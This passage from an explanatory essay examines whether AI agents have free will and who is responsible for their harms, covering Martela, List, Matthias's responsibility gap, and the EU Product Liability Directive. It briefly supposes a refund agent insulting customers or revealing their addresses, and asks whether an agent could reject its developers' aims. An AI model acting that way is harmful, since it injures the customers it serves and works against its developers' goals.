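Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies List's three conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the ability to act, and concludes that they have "functional free will". According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela examined Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and the Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela argues that we have to assume both agents have free will to understand how they work and predict what they will do.

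Voyager fits the conditions fairly well. It sets itself goals, breaks them into plans and changes its tactics when something goes wrong, and "it is looking for iron because it wants a better pickaxe" is a far more useful explanation than a series of multiplications. The drone adds little because it is fictional and its author decides how it behaves. List welcomes Martela's approach but doesn't claim that current systems have free will. He also objects to the word "functional" because it makes this sound like a lesser kind of free will than some physical kind.

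Two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran think that both accounts call the wrong thing free will. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes three levels:

| Level | What it requires | Do current AI systems have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional autonomy | Pursuing fixed goals flexibly, without human intervention at each step | Yes |
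| Strong free will | Also revising one's ultimate goals in the light of values, which the authors think requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride | No |
| Moral responsibility | Also being sensitive to norms and able to reflect on reasons | No |

One worry is that if any sufficiently complex system is free, its developers can claim that the system made the decision and they didn't. This has been called algorithmic responsibility evasion.

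Some of their criticism doesn't apply to List. They write that he treats high-level states such as goals as summaries with no causal effect, but his third condition requires these states to make a difference to what the system does. He also states that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thinking as well as free will. Great apes probably have free will on his account, but people don't hold them morally responsible. Martela likewise calls free will only one of the conditions for moral responsibility, although he adds that responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent.

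A stronger objection is that an AI agent's goals come from its developers. Voyager's designers gave it the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible, and all its smaller goals serve that one. People don't choose their first goals either, and List argues that if free will required control over everything that shaped us, nobody would have it. But adults sometimes reject what their parents wanted for them. Whether an AI agent could reject its developers' aims is a better question than whether it is deterministic, because researchers could investigate it by experiment.

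The paper also claims that such a change requires consciousness, which is harder to support. It cites studies in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they thought the robots were conscious, but these studies show what people believe about free will, not what it requires. *Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) concludes nearly the opposite, that free will comes in degrees and that a system may not need consciousness to have some of it.

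The worry about evasion remains however these questions are settled, because one party can be responsible without making another less so. A delivery driver who chooses to speed is responsible for the accident, and the company that set an impossible schedule may be responsible too. So even if the bank's model had made a fully free choice, the bank couldn't excuse itself by saying "the system decided".

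### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. In his view, it is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's actions only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee its behaviour. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't foresee its behaviour, because it depends on what the machine has learned. The machine can't take the blame either. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a "responsibility gap".

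The weak point is how much someone has to foresee to be responsible. In 1963 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided a case about an open manhole in Edinburgh that workers had left unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him severely. Although nobody could reasonably have expected the explosion, anyone could have expected that a lamp might burn a child, and the judges decided that being able to foresee this kind of harm was enough.

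By that standard, much of the gap closes. The shop can't predict which customer its refund agent will insult or whose address it will reveal, but it can easily foresee that a language model may do such things. It can also use tests to estimate a rough upper limit on how often they will happen, as explained earlier. If it launches the agent anyway, it has chosen to take that risk, and it can also set limits such as the cap on refunds.

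Matthias's argument still applies where a machine causes a kind of harm that nobody could have anticipated after reasonable testing. There may then be nobody to blame, as with a lightning strike. The law can still determine who pays. Many countries, for example, make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the injuries it causes, even if the keeper was careful.

Responsibility can also be hard to locate because many people are involved. One company trains the model, another runs the server, a third writes the instructions and a customer types the request. Anders Sandberg and Heather Bradshaw-Martin, whose abstract is also in *Beyond AI*, suggest making self-driving cars with different ethical settings. Users could pick the one closest to their own convictions and so keep part of the responsibility. This makes sense for dilemmas the settings cover, but someone who picks a cautious setting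 has no influence over a fault in the car's cameras.

If the operator has logged everything that entered or left the system and can repeat the run, investigators can change one thing at a time and find out whether the harm came from the instructions, the weights or a fault in the server. Without such records, each company involved can blame the others, and nobody can prove any of them wrong. Repeatability can make it possible to decide who ought to be responsible, though it doesn't settle the question by itself.

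### When the victim can't explain the machine

European product liability law has traditionally required a manufacturer to pay for an injury even if it wasn't careless, provided the injured person can prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This is hard to prove when the product is opaque. If an AI system that controls a boiler lets the water get far too hot and someone is scalded, few people could show what went wrong inside the network.

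The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical or scientific complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the injured person shows that whatever is to be presumed is likely. The directive lists having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty.

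The manufacturer can then try to prove the opposite, and is much better placed to do so if it kept proper records and can repeat the run. This gives companies a reason to build systems whose runs can be recorded and repeated. The court only has to decide who is liable if the facts remain unknown, not whether the boiler's controller made a choice or whether anyone could ever fully understand it.

Under the directive, unpredictability is also not a general excuse. According to its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. Manufacturers are exempt if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may disallow this exemption, but where they allow it, a small part of Matthias's responsibility gap remains in law.

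The loan applicant can't use the directive, however, because it covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not a wrongly refused loan. She would have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.
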